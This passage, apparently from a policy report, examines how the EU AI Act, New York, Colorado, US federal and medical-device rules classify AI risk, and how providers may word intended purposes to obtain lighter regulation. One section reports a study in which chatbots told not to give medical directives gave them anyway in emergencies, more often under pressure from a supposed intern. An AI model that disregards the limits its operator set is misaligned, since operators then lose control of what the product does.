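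These are sensible answers to the obvious tricks, but they all depend on what the provider has written. Suppose its documents consistently describe the product as a tool for organising CVs, and customers discover that they can get a ranking out of it. Misuse is outside the intended purpose by definition, even when it is reasonably foreseeable. Under the Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The supermarket chain could therefore have to produce technical documentation for software it did not write, and it would need the firm's help to do so. It would also need to realise that it had changed the system's purpose, and its recruiters may not think of sorting a column that way.

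The condition on improving human work is also awkwardly worded. Improvements must not change the rights or the legal or economic position of the people affected, yet software that flags errors in finished work can qualify. If it finds a real error in a benefits decision and an official corrects it, somebody's position changes. Presumably the Commission means that the software must not make the change itself, in which case the test again depends on what the human does.

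The legal service's objection also still has merit. According to the European Commission, a system that meets one of the conditions may count as posing no significant risk even though certain risks remain, and the provider makes no separate assessment of risk. It helps that the conditions must be read in light of the requirement not to influence the outcome materially. But this uses influence as a proxy for risk, and it can be a poor one. Detecting duplicates is a narrow procedural task, and recital 53 of the Act lists it as an example. If a detector mistakes two asylum applicants with the same name for one person and an official deletes a file, the harm is severe. The FDA's method would at least have recorded the high consequence alongside the low influence.

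The guidelines will not be strictly binding even once adopted, because the Court of Justice has the final say here too. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page describes the text as a draft awaiting formal adoption. Freshfields nevertheless expects it to shape market practice and what supervisors ask for, so it would be risky for lawyers to advise a provider against following it.

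### What the register will show

Because providers classify their own systems, outsiders need a way to find out which ones have claimed the exemption. The 2024 Act provided one by requiring providers to register exempted systems in the EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish this requirement, which would have left only the written assessment in the provider's files. Authorities could still have asked for the assessment. But *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position paper by the digital rights network EDRi and eight other organisations, points out that they would not necessarily have known which providers to ask.

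Parliament and the Council kept the registration duty but shortened the form. Section B of Annex VIII lists what the provider of an exempted system must enter. The amending regulation deletes point 7, a short summary of the grounds for treating the system as not high-risk, and point 9, the list of member states where the system was available. Providers must still enter their own name, the system's name, status and intended purpose, and the condition they rely on for the exemption.

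An entry for the PDF converter might therefore read "converts CVs to a standard format; narrow procedural task; on the market". This shows which exemption the firm has claimed, but not why the firm thinks the condition applies. A reader who suspected that the converter also put the strongest CVs first would have no statement to compare with the product's behaviour.

In recital 22, the European Union says the change is meant to reduce costs and make registration more proportionate. It still calls registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but argues that the change does not weaken protection, because exempted systems pose no significant risk and authorities can request the assessment. EDRi objects that requiring less disclosure makes it harder for regulators, researchers and affected people to check whether providers have classified their systems correctly. It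 adds that people will struggle to track a system across the EU without the list of countries.

EDRi has the stronger argument. The recital's argument about risk assumes that the provider classified the system correctly, which is what the register was supposed to let people check. The savings must also be tiny, because the provider still has to write the full assessment and could summarize it in minutes. The Commission's own staff estimated that the whole registration costs about €100 per system. Even boilerplate summaries have some use to an investigator, because a company that has published a false reason has a harder time calling it a misunderstanding. That weakens the best argument for the deletion, which is that many summaries would have been boilerplate.

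Removing the countries from entries causes a more practical problem, because enforcement is mostly national. An official in Lisbon who reads an entry cannot tell from it whether the system is for sale in Portugal, and so whether it is worth investigating.

The rules for listed uses do not apply yet, so no one knows how often providers will claim the exemption or how often they will be wrong. Evidence of how influence tests work in practice has to come from places that already have them.

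### New York City, Colorado and the US government

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation about job candidates or employees up for promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, and they must publish a summary and notify candidates. But the law applies only if employers use the software's output "to substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the city's consumer and worker protection department defined that phrase narrowly. An employer is covered only if it relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached from other factors.

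Suppose the supermarket chain opens a store in Queens and ranks candidates by a weighted total. If the software's score counts for 40% and an interview and a work sample for 30% each, the chain needs an audit. If it lowers the score's weight to 30% and raises the other two to 35% each, it probably doesn't, although the score will still determine the outcome in many close cases. The chain sets the weights, and nobody outside the company can see them. Under the Commission's draft, the same tool would be high-risk in Europe with either set of weights.

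Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the 373 employers without an audit report may have used no such software, or used it in a way that honestly fell outside the definition. Others may have described their use so that it seemed to fall outside, not heard of the law, or ignored it. "Null compliance" means that an outsider cannot tell these cases apart. Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered and need not publish anything if they are not, so a missing audit is not evidence that an employer broke the law or understated its software's influence.

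The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also found that most of their test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software did not reach the right department, so the small number of complaints is a poor measure of how many people had grounds to complain. The audit is good evidence of weak enforcement and some evidence that employers fail to comply, but the auditors described the cases only as potential non-compliance and did not establish that any employer had lied about how much its software mattered.

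Colorado chose a much broader test in 2024. Its act covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan or housing. A factor was substantial if it helped make the decision and could alter the outcome. A score worth 30% of the total would easily have met that test. But the act excluded systems for narrow procedural tasks and for detecting patterns in decisions, in language much like the EU's.

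Colorado's 2024 act was never tested in practice, because lawmakers postponed it and then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law, due to start on 1 January 2027, covers automated technology that materially influences a consequential decision, meaning that its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the result. The new duties are lighter. The law drops the 2024 act's impact assessments and puts more emphasis on notices and on explanations after an unfavourable decision. A broad influence test is easier to defend when it triggers lighter duties, and organisations also have less to gain from arguing that they aren't covered. It is unknown whether Colorado's employers and lenders will make that argument less often as a result.

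The US federal government applies a narrower test to itself. Under a White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, an agency's AI is "high-impact" when its output serves as a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. AI can meet this test even with human oversight. The word "principal" weakens the test, because a caseworker who has a risk score, an interview and a file may have no principal basis for a decision, and the agency can say so in good faith.

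The memorandum partly compensates by listing uses that are presumed to be high-impact. An agency that disagrees about a listed use has to document its reasons. Agencies also publish inventories of their AI, and the 2025 form had a separate answer for uses that the agency presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. This answer helps readers see where to look for understatement. The EU's register will do the same for private companies, in less detail.

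The inventories prove little about how honestly agencies apply the test. In the 2024 inventories, compiled under an earlier memorandum with a similar test for effects on rights, agencies reported roughly 2,100 uses and classified about 350, or one in six, as affecting rights or safety. That share could be low simply because most government AI summarises documents and answers staff questions. The Government Accountability Office had also found in December 2023 that 15 of 20 agencies' inventories contained incomplete or inaccurate data, so bad record-keeping needs to be ruled out before anyone suspects dishonesty.

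### Looking at the user's reliance: the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in a credit-scoring case it decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells that figure to banks and other businesses. After a bank refused a loan to a woman with a poor score, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

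The question was whether Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, applied to SCHUFA. It would not apply if calculating a score was only preparation for the bank's decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Court relied on a finding by the German court that referred the case that, for consumer loans, an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

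The Court was worried about a gap in protection. SCHUFA knew how the score worked but claimed not to have decided anything. On its reading, the woman could have been entitled to an explanation only from the bank, which made the decision but did not know how the score worked and so could not explain it. The same gap can open whenever one company builds a model and another uses it, including between the German firm and its supermarket customer.

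SCHUFA's position is the closest these cases come to a confirmed underestimate of influence. But the company made its legal argument openly, on a point the courts had not settled, and nobody found that it had concealed how banks used its scores. That is very different from Robodebt, where officials left the averaging out of a Cabinet paper.

The ruling has the advantage of measuring influence by how people act on the output. Adding a disclaimer, or a human who approves whatever the score suggests, does not change the result. But the test gives providers much less certainty, because the same score can count as a decision at one bank and an input at another, and the bureau may not know which. The test also applies after the fact, when there are refusals to count, whereas the AI Act requires an answer before the first sale.

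The two could be combined. The provider would classify its system by intended purpose, as it does now, and after some months customers would report how often they had departed from the output and what other evidence they had used. If the supermarket's recruiters never opened an application below the fortieth, the logs would show this regardless of what the provider had promised in its brochure.

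## What medical device makers do when the label sets the burden

Medical device companies have worked for decades under the arrangement that the AI Act will bring to hiring software. The maker states an intended purpose, and that statement largely decides how much scrutiny the product gets. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, cites a 2010 survey of 204 mostly early-stage companies, which put the average cost of getting a device through the FDA at $24 million for a moderate-risk device and $75 million for a high-risk one. Companies may overstate their costs in a survey about regulation, but a gap that large would still give a maker reason to word the intended purpose carefully.

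### How software gets its class

In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national regulators coordinate their rules, published a grid that sorts software into categories I to IV by the seriousness of the patient's condition and what the output does. Software "informs" a decision if nobody will act on its output soon. It "drives" the decision if the output aids a diagnosis or treatment, or sorts patients by urgency. It "diagnoses or treats" if people act on the output directly. Like the FDA's test for drug evidence, the grid combines stakes with influence.

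The table shows these categories and, in brackets, the EU class that official guidance matches to each. The EU classes, from lowest to highest, are I, IIa, IIb and III.

| Patient's condition | Informs | Drives | Diagnoses or treats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | II (class IIa) | III (class IIb) | IV (class III) |
| Serious | I (class IIa) | II (class IIa) | III (class IIb) |
| Non-serious | I (class IIa) | I (class IIa) | II (class IIa) |

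The binding text is Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is class IIa. It is class IIb if such a decision could seriously worsen a person's health or lead to surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors physiological processes is IIa or IIb, and all other software is class I. The rule doesn't use the terms "informing" and "driving", which enter only through non-binding guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the national authorities. An assessor may therefore apply the rule's text instead of the grid a maker relied on.

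The requirements for medical device software and its documentation are almost the same in every risk class, according to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers. The class does affect who reads the documents. Makers of class I software certify their own products, but from class IIa upwards they need a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to assess products before sale. *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from COCIR, the trade association for medical imaging and health IT, adds that in a higher class the notified body samples the technical documentation more often and the maker reports more often. Class III devices also need a clinical investigation, with some exceptions.

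The line between class I and class IIa matters for the AI Act too, because Article 6(1) covers only products that need an outside assessment. A maker who stays in class I therefore usually avoids both sets of heavier duties. The Commission proposed in December 2025 to take medical devices out of most of the Act, but according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 to keep them fully in scope.

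### One symptom checker under three labels

Suppose a company builds an app that asks a user 20 questions, returns a ranked list of possible conditions, and suggests how urgently to seek care. The company could describe the same code in three ways.

| Stated intended purpose | Probable EU class | What the evidence has to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helps members of the public prepare for a doctor's appointment by listing conditions linked to their symptoms | I, on a lenient reading | The lists are accurate enough to be useful in the appointment |
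| Suggests diagnoses to doctors treating minor complaints, such as colds | IIa | The right diagnosis is usually on the list |
| Tells people with chest pain whether to call an ambulance | III on the text of Rule 11, IIb on the MDCG's grid | The app very rarely tells someone with an emergency to wait |

The lenient reading of the appointment label follows the Johner Institute's rule of thumb that software belongs in class I if only patients will use it and it does not monitor physiological processes. The institute makes an exception for software that gives patients a doctor's task, such as prescribing. An official could object that a doctor will see the list and that it will influence the diagnosis, which would put the app in class IIa.

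Evidence requirements depend on the label because makers have to support each medical claim with clinical evidence, as MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019) explains. For the ambulance label, suppose the company wants to show with 95% confidence that the app misses fewer than 1% of emergencies. Even if the app makes no mistakes, the company needs to test it on about 300 real emergencies. If one user in 20 has an emergency, that means recruiting about 6,000 people and finding out what was wrong with each of them. For the appointment label, a much smaller study might be enough. Yet someone with chest pain can download the app under either label and will get the same answer.

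EU law limits the company's choice of wording by determining the intended purpose from the label, the instructions, the sales material and the maker's own clinical evaluation together, a rule close to the AI Act's. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) recommends that makers also state the disease, the patients, the users, the setting and how the output fits into clinical work, and that they avoid very general language. Describing an app as "for wellbeing support" would omit most of these details. The need to sell the software also discourages modest claims to some extent, since a hospital or insurer has little reason to pay for software whose maker says not to rely on it.

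### False statements, careful wording and redesign

A company that wants a lower risk class can lie about what its product does, word the intended purpose carefully, or make the product less dangerous. Only lying is clearly misconduct, and regulators should want companies to make the product less dangerous. Careful wording may understate what the product does or accurately describe a modest product, depending on how people use it.

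Proven lies about class are hard to find. In the two best-known disputes, the companies were open about what their software did.

Babylon, a London company that collapsed in 2023, offered a chatbot that asked users about their symptoms, then suggested possible causes and where to seek care. Babylon had certified it as a class I device, so no outside body assessed it before launch. David Watkins, a hospital consultant, spent years publishing examples in which the chatbot failed to recognise signs of serious illness, including heart attacks. In December 2020 the UK's device regulator, the MHRA, wrote to Watkins that his concerns were valid and that it shared them, as TechCrunch reported in March 2021.

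The older EU directive, which the UK was then applying, left most software of this kind in class I, so Babylon probably didn't misclassify the app. The company's wording is more open to criticism. The app presented its results as information and not as a diagnosis, but in 2018 the company announced that its AI had scored 81% on questions modelled on the British exam for general practitioners. Hamish Fraser and colleagues replied in The Lancet that year that Babylon had no convincing evidence that the system could outperform doctors in any realistic situation. A regulator could reasonably have asked whether the disclaimer or the publicity described the product.

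The other dispute began in July 2025, when the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a US company whose wristband gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. WHOOP called the feature a wellness product, which US law largely exempts from device rules. The FDA replied that estimating blood pressure is inherently linked to diagnosing high or low blood pressure, and that a wrong reading could have serious consequences for the user. WHOOP disagreed publicly and kept the feature. It knew how to obtain clearance, having already done so for the electrocardiogram on the same band. Two months after the letter, Apple instead obtained FDA clearance for a watch feature that warns of possible hypertension without giving a blood pressure figure.

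In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance to let a non-invasive wearable estimate blood pressure as a wellness product, if the maker doesn't offer the figure for diagnosing or managing a disease and meets several other conditions. A feature very like the one in the warning letter could now qualify with better wording and no new hardware. A count of understated products might therefore have included WHOOP's in 2025 and left it out a year later. Separately, US law exempts some decision support whose basis a clinician can check.

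Good evidence of redesign is scarce, perhaps partly because redesign does little to lower a device's EU class. Suppose the symptom checker's maker adds a fixed rule that sends anyone reporting chest pain to the emergency number before the model runs. That would prevent some of the worst errors. But the Johner Institute explains that classification treats software as a black box and ignores protective measures inside it. For the rule to help with classification, the maker also has to rewrite the intended purpose to exclude chest pain. A competitor could make the same edit without adding the safeguard and argue for the same class, though its clinical evaluation ought to look worse.

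The EU's transition periods also discourage redesign. Makers who had certified software in class I under the old directive before 26 May 2021 could keep selling it even if Rule 11 put it in a higher class, as long as they did not significantly change its design or purpose. Lawmakers first allowed this until May 2024, then extended it to the end of 2028 for makers who applied to a notified body in time. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) attributes the repeated extensions to shortages and to critical devices leaving the market. Using the extra time is legal and requires no careful wording, but a company that wants to replace its model with a better one has to consider whether the device will lose its old class. The AI Act's exemption for systems already in service creates the same problem.

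### What happened when US devices moved to a lower class

These cases show what companies can do, but not how much harm a lower class causes. The best quantitative evidence comes from the United States, where the FDA sometimes lowers the class of a whole type of device. *Bridging the Regulatory Divide* (2025) gives bandages as an example of class I, the lowest US class, and CT scanners as an example of class II. Most makers of class II devices use the 510(k) procedure, which requires them to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. Class III devices generally need full approval based on clinical evidence.

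Rogers compared device types before and after the FDA changed their class, using device types with similar histories that stayed in their class as controls. Twelve of the changes were from class III to class II, including the one for soft contact lenses. Another 56 device types in the main analysis moved from class II to class I, which includes devices such as ventilator tubing.

| Outcome | Class III to II | Class II to I |
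| --- | --- | --- |
| Patents | Up at least 140% | Up 62%, not significant with the preferred controls |
| New firms entering | Up 600% in FDA submissions | Up 72% in patent data |
| Prices of related procedures | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious injuries and deaths | No consistent change, with a possible rise in hospitalisations | Hospitalisations down 61–71%, deaths possibly down 40–70% |

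Some of the percentages are based on very small numbers. The 600% increase is from 0.1 new firms per device type a year, or one every ten years, to roughly one every 17 months. The baseline for deaths was 0.2 a year.

Rogers attributes the surprising fall in injuries to legal liability. US courts used to give makers of many class II devices some protection from lawsuits because the FDA had cleared them. When a device moved to class I, its maker lost that protection and had more reason to prevent injuries. The share of device types with at least one new patent that emphasised safety roughly doubled, and injuries fell more at large firms, which can't escape a big judgment by going bankrupt. In 2015 the FDA deregulated another group of devices whose makers had already lost the legal protection, and Rogers found no change in their safety. This is a good test of the explanation, and it suggests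 that liability, rather than the lower class, reduced injuries.

Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* raises a serious problem with the injury data. The FDA's database added sources of reports during the 1990s, with distributors and voluntary reports arriving in 1993 and manufacturers in 1996. Many of the moves to class I happened around the same time, so the counts before and after those moves cover different sources. The similar trends before the moves are less reassuring than they look because so few reports existed then. In the December 2025 version, Rogers also measures serious events as a share of all reports and, for 15 of the device types, per medical procedure, with similar results. This helps, but new kinds of reporters may report a different mix of serious and minor events, which would distort the share as well.

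Even if the injury results are right, they do little to justify a company lowering its own device's class. The FDA chose device types that were low-risk for their class, partly based on their injury records, while a company may care more about cost. The devices were also old. Rogers estimates that a move from class III to II no longer worsens safety once a device type has been on the market for about 30 years, and a move from class II to I after about 63. Hardly any medical AI is 30 years old.

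Research on predicates is less reassuring about light review. In a 2023 JAMA study, Kushal Kadakia and colleagues examined 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that were subject to the FDA's most serious type of recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates they could identify, 44% had relied on a predicate with a recall of the same severity. New devices based on recalled predicates were about six times as likely to have such a recall as matched devices without a recalled predicate. Makers propose their own predicates, so they have some room to choose a convenient one. But some designs are dangerous, and devices based on them will have more recalls even when makers choose predicates honestly.

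None of this measures misclassification, and no published study seems to have done so for medical software. A researcher could draw a random sample of products, have several assessors classify each one without seeing the maker's choice, and count how often the maker's class was lower. The assessors would first have to agree with each other, and they might not. The Johner Institute rejects the MDCG's view that monitoring software usually provides information for diagnosis, and finds that decisions about apps in Germany's directory of prescribable health apps are sometimes inconsistent. Without such a study, nobody can say whether makers often understate their software's class or have done so only in a few famous cases.

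### What the public learns from a higher class

A higher class brings in outside assessors, but most of what they read stays confidential. EU law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. So when a symptom checker moves from class I to IIa or IIb, a notified body assesses it, but patients get no new summary. In the US, the comparable step produces a public document because the FDA publishes summaries of the devices it clears.

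In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Jana Fehr and colleagues (2024) examined what the public could find out about 14 radiology AI products, all in the EU's class IIb. They searched the makers' websites, scientific papers and the EU's device database for answers to 55 questions about development, testing, ethics and limitations, and gave half marks for partial answers. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. Information about the training data and about when not to use the product was often missing. All 14 makers had passed an outside assessment by a notified body, which in principle had access to much of what the researchers could not find.

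The American summaries are no better. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices*, published in 2025, scored the summaries of 1,012 AI devices on 17 points, such as whether they described the training data and reported accuracy. The average score was 3.3. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no measure of performance. Scores rose by only 0.88 points after the FDA issued guidelines in 2021.

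These scores measure whether information is present, not whether it is useful, and the two checklists are too different to compare. Neither study can show what a higher class adds, because the European products were all in one class and nearly all the American devices were cleared through 510(k). The studies do show that official review and public transparency are separate. A legislator who wants patients or researchers to see test results has to require publication directly, because putting a product in a higher class won't make those results public.

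### Whether Rule 11 is too strict, and the plan to change it

Device makers answer the charge of understating by saying that Rule 11 puts nearly all software in too high a class. If a harmless app starts in the wrong class, careful wording may only move it back to the right one. Industry lawyers largely agree about the facts. Gleiss Lutz says virtually no software is class I under the current rule. The Johner Institute objects that the rule is based on how severe a harm could be, not how likely it is, and that notified bodies are badly overworked, so useful products reach patients late or never.

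The institute's clients would benefit from a looser rule, but the institute admits that Rule 11 puts some software in too low a risk class. The rule applies to software that provides information for medical decisions or monitors the body, so it may not cover an app that delivers a treatment someone else has chosen. The institute's own examples of class I software include programs that help people change addictive behaviour, where bad advice could contribute to a relapse. A rule can therefore be too strict on average and still classify some dangerous products too low.

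The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), adopted on 16 December 2025, would rewrite Rule 11 to make class I the starting point and bring the IMDRF's terms into the law. Baker McKenzie (2025) says the main benefit of a lower class is that makers would no longer need a notified body.

The draft may not deliver that benefit. It lists exceptions for critical, serious and non-serious situations, and even the last leads to class IIa. COCIR points out that this leaves nothing obvious in class I. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, also thinks the draft misses its aim, and Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* predicts that almost all medical software will remain in class IIa or higher. The exceptions also overlap. Software that only informs decisions in a critical situation has its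 own class IIa exception but also seems to fit the broader class III exception for critical situations, and makers must apply the strictest rule that fits. A Commission official conceded that the IMDRF's grid is hard to put into legal prose, according to the regulatory professionals' society RAPS.

COCIR also warns that manufacturers could still write "informing" instead of "driving" when stating a device's intended purpose, and that this leaves obvious room for strategic positioning. This is unusually frank for a trade association discussing its own members, but COCIR gives no examples of anyone doing it.

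COCIR would drop the two verbs and classify software by whether a healthcare professional oversees its use. An official could then ask whether someone reviews the output before acting, whether that person can override it, and whether the review is more than a formality. These questions are better because an official can answer them by looking at a hospital's actual practice. But the class would still depend on the oversight the maker intends, even though the maker doesn't control staffing on the ward. The sepsis alert sorts patients in a critical condition by urgency, which under the Commission's draft means at least class IIb. Under COCIR's text it would be class IIa, because a physician responds to the alarm. It would stay in class IIa even at a hospital with too few doctors to examine each patient, where staff might simply follow the alarm.

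The European Parliament's health committee has approved a version of the proposal that keeps most of it, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. The Council adopted its own position on 8 December 2026. In *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband, the German testing industry's association, welcomed some of the Council's position but warned that fewer independent checks and weaker requirements for AI would create safety gaps. Several of the association's members earn money from those checks, but its alternative is still worth considering. Makers who have demonstrated high quality and safety would get less frequent checks and lower costs. This would reward a company for improving its product rather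 than its label.

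## Tying duties to opacity: the rules and proposals that do it

Few laws make a company's duties depend on how hard its software is to understand. The clearest example is the US exemption for clinical decision support, software that gives health professionals information or advice about a patient's care. In December 2016 Congress removed such software from the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria, so it needs no clearance from the FDA. The fourth criterion is that the professional can check the basis for the software's advice.

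### The American exemption for software a doctor can check

FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency reads the criteria. Some of the failing examples in this table also fail other criteria.

| | The software must | Example that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors | Measuring a nodule on a CT scan |
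| 2 | Work with medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single test result or a guideline | Reading a glucose monitor every 30 minutes |
| 3 | Support or advise a health professional without directing the decision | Calculating insulin doses for patients |
| 4 | Let the professional independently review the basis for its advice | Suggesting follow-up care without disclosing which parts of the patient's record it used |

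The first two criteria exclude software for scans and heart traces, even when it is easy to follow. The third excludes software for patients, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules against some of it. In the US, the symptom checker's maker would therefore do better to say that only doctors will use the app, whereas in Europe naming patients as the only users may put it in the lightest class.

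The FDA recommends that a maker seeking to meet the fourth criterion state what the software is for, who should use it and on which patients. The maker should list the inputs and explain in plain language how the algorithm was developed and tested, including the data and the results of clinical studies. With each recommendation it makes, the software should show the relevant facts about the patient and flag anything missing. A maker can use another method if it also lets the professional review the basis for the software's recommendations.

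In two of the FDA's examples, a program searches a database of clinical studies and ranks drugs for a particular patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program identifies the full study reports, summarises how strong each study is and shows which ones best match the patient, so it is exempt. The depression program does not provide the full reports or show which ones match, so it is a device, even though it could run on the same code as the cancer program.

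So the test is what the user can check, not how the model works inside. The guidance calls for the same plain-language account "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary". That works well against secrecy, because a maker can escape regulation by disclosing more. Its effect on intrinsic opacity is less clear. Another of the FDA's examples is an algorithm, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the test because its maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the datasets or the key variables behind each recommendation. If the algorithm were a neural network, the maker could publish the inputs and the make-up of the datasets, and generate the key variables with a post-hoc explanation. The guidance does not settle whether that would be enough. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from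 FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, criticizes the FDA for announcing the document as being about AI and then not addressing AI in it.

The exemption also depends little on the stakes. A bad ranking of chemotherapy drugs could kill someone, yet the cancer program needs no FDA review. In the EU, the same program would be at least class IIa. Congress did allow the health secretary to bring software back under regulation if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. But the secretary has to find out about the problem first, and an exempt maker applies the criteria to its own product without submitting anything to the FDA.

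### What changed in January 2026

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA read the third criterion as requiring a list of options, so when only one option made medical sense, the maker had to add others for the doctor to reject. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, such software can now recommend a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history. Covington points out that the FDA has changed only its enforcement, not its reading of the law, and has not defined "clinically appropriate".

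The FDA also changed its grounds for excluding software for time-critical decisions. In 2022 it excluded this software under the third criterion, and critics said the exclusion had no basis in the statute. It now uses the fourth criterion, because a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. Covington notes that the practical result is about the same. The FDA still does not say how urgent a decision has to be.

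The new reasoning is better, though, because it treats opacity as partly a matter of time. A risk score that a cardiologist can examine in a clinic with time to spare may be impossible to check in an emergency department. In the FDA's example, a program that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can be exempt from device rules if it predicts future risk in general, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The sepsis alert doesn't qualify for the exemption for the same reason. The guidance lists sepsis alarms as devices, which would include a points table simple enough to memorise as well as Duke's neural network.

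### Chatbots that give both kinds of advice

The exemption assumes that software has a stable function for the maker to describe. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions could give a chatbot such a function. They told 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 that the models were decision-support tools without FDA authorisation and must not give specific directives, especially in emergencies. They then asked each model about preventive care and an emergency in each of five medical fields, and repeated every scenario five times.

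All the final answers on preventive care stayed within the rules. In the emergencies, every GPT-4 answer and 52% of Llama-3's included the kind of specific diagnosis or treatment that would make the software a medical device. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's guidance to the prompt did not change the overall rates. After a further message from a supposed intern who didn't know what to do, the models gave device-like advice in 36% to 80% of cases, depending on the model and prompt.

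The study had only 25 emergency answers per model and prompt, and the models are now long out of date. It tested whether the models gave directives, not whether a doctor could have checked the basis for them. Breaking the rule was often right, since a chatbot is not safer for refusing to recommend an ambulance for a cardiac arrest. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with the one in their table where Llama-3 recommends aspirin for an opioid overdose. The study does establish that a maker could not get these models to meet the criteria just by quoting the criteria to them.

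In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper seeking feedback on generative AI in medical devices, which Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises. The paper would grade risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The FDA also asks whether software is riskier when its users are less able to judge its answers, as patients may be, or generalist doctors using a specialist's tool. In this approach, opacity to the user is one factor in estimating risk. The paper also notes that a chatbot may begin with general information and become more directive, so a product's risk could change within a single conversation.

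The FDA received hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). It has not proposed a policy change, and its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether new approaches would need new legislation. Some critics think existing law is enough. *AI in Medicine* (Martin and Peile, 2026) argues that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health is already an unregulated medical device because its intended use includes diagnosing symptoms and referring people for care.

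### More paperwork for models that learn from data

A second American rule uses the type of model as a rough stand-in for opacity. The federal health IT office, ONC, certifies software for electronic health records. Its 2023 rule separates "evidence-based" decision support, which applies rules such as a clinical guideline, from "predictive" tools, which learn from data. Predictive tools face higher standards, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Developers must supply 31 items of information about a predictive tool and 13 about an evidence-based one.

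This test is easier to apply than the FDA's fourth criterion, because a developer knows whether its model learned from data, but it is a less accurate measure of opacity. A regression with five inputs counts as predictive, although a doctor could calculate its output by hand, while a guideline with hundreds of branching rules counts as evidence-based.

ONC has proposed to drop the extra information, often called the AI model card. The card applies to predictive tools that developers supply as part of certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). ONC says in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* that the wider package is meant to reduce burden and costs for developers and providers. Without the card, hospitals would depend more on what makers publish to meet the FDA's fourth criterion, and no official checks that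 material in advance.

### Banning the black box, or making it compete

Documents can't remove intrinsic opacity, so another approach is to restrict opaque models directly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes two proposals. The first would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model (one that people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules) performed equally well. The second, weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task.

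Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke, rejects the usual assumption that accuracy requires complexity, at least for data with meaningful variables such as age or income. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. A defendant can read these rules and object to any part of them, including the use of sex.

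Complexity also causes mistakes. If staff have a 1% chance of mistyping each of 130 answers, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error, whereas the three rules depend on only three facts.

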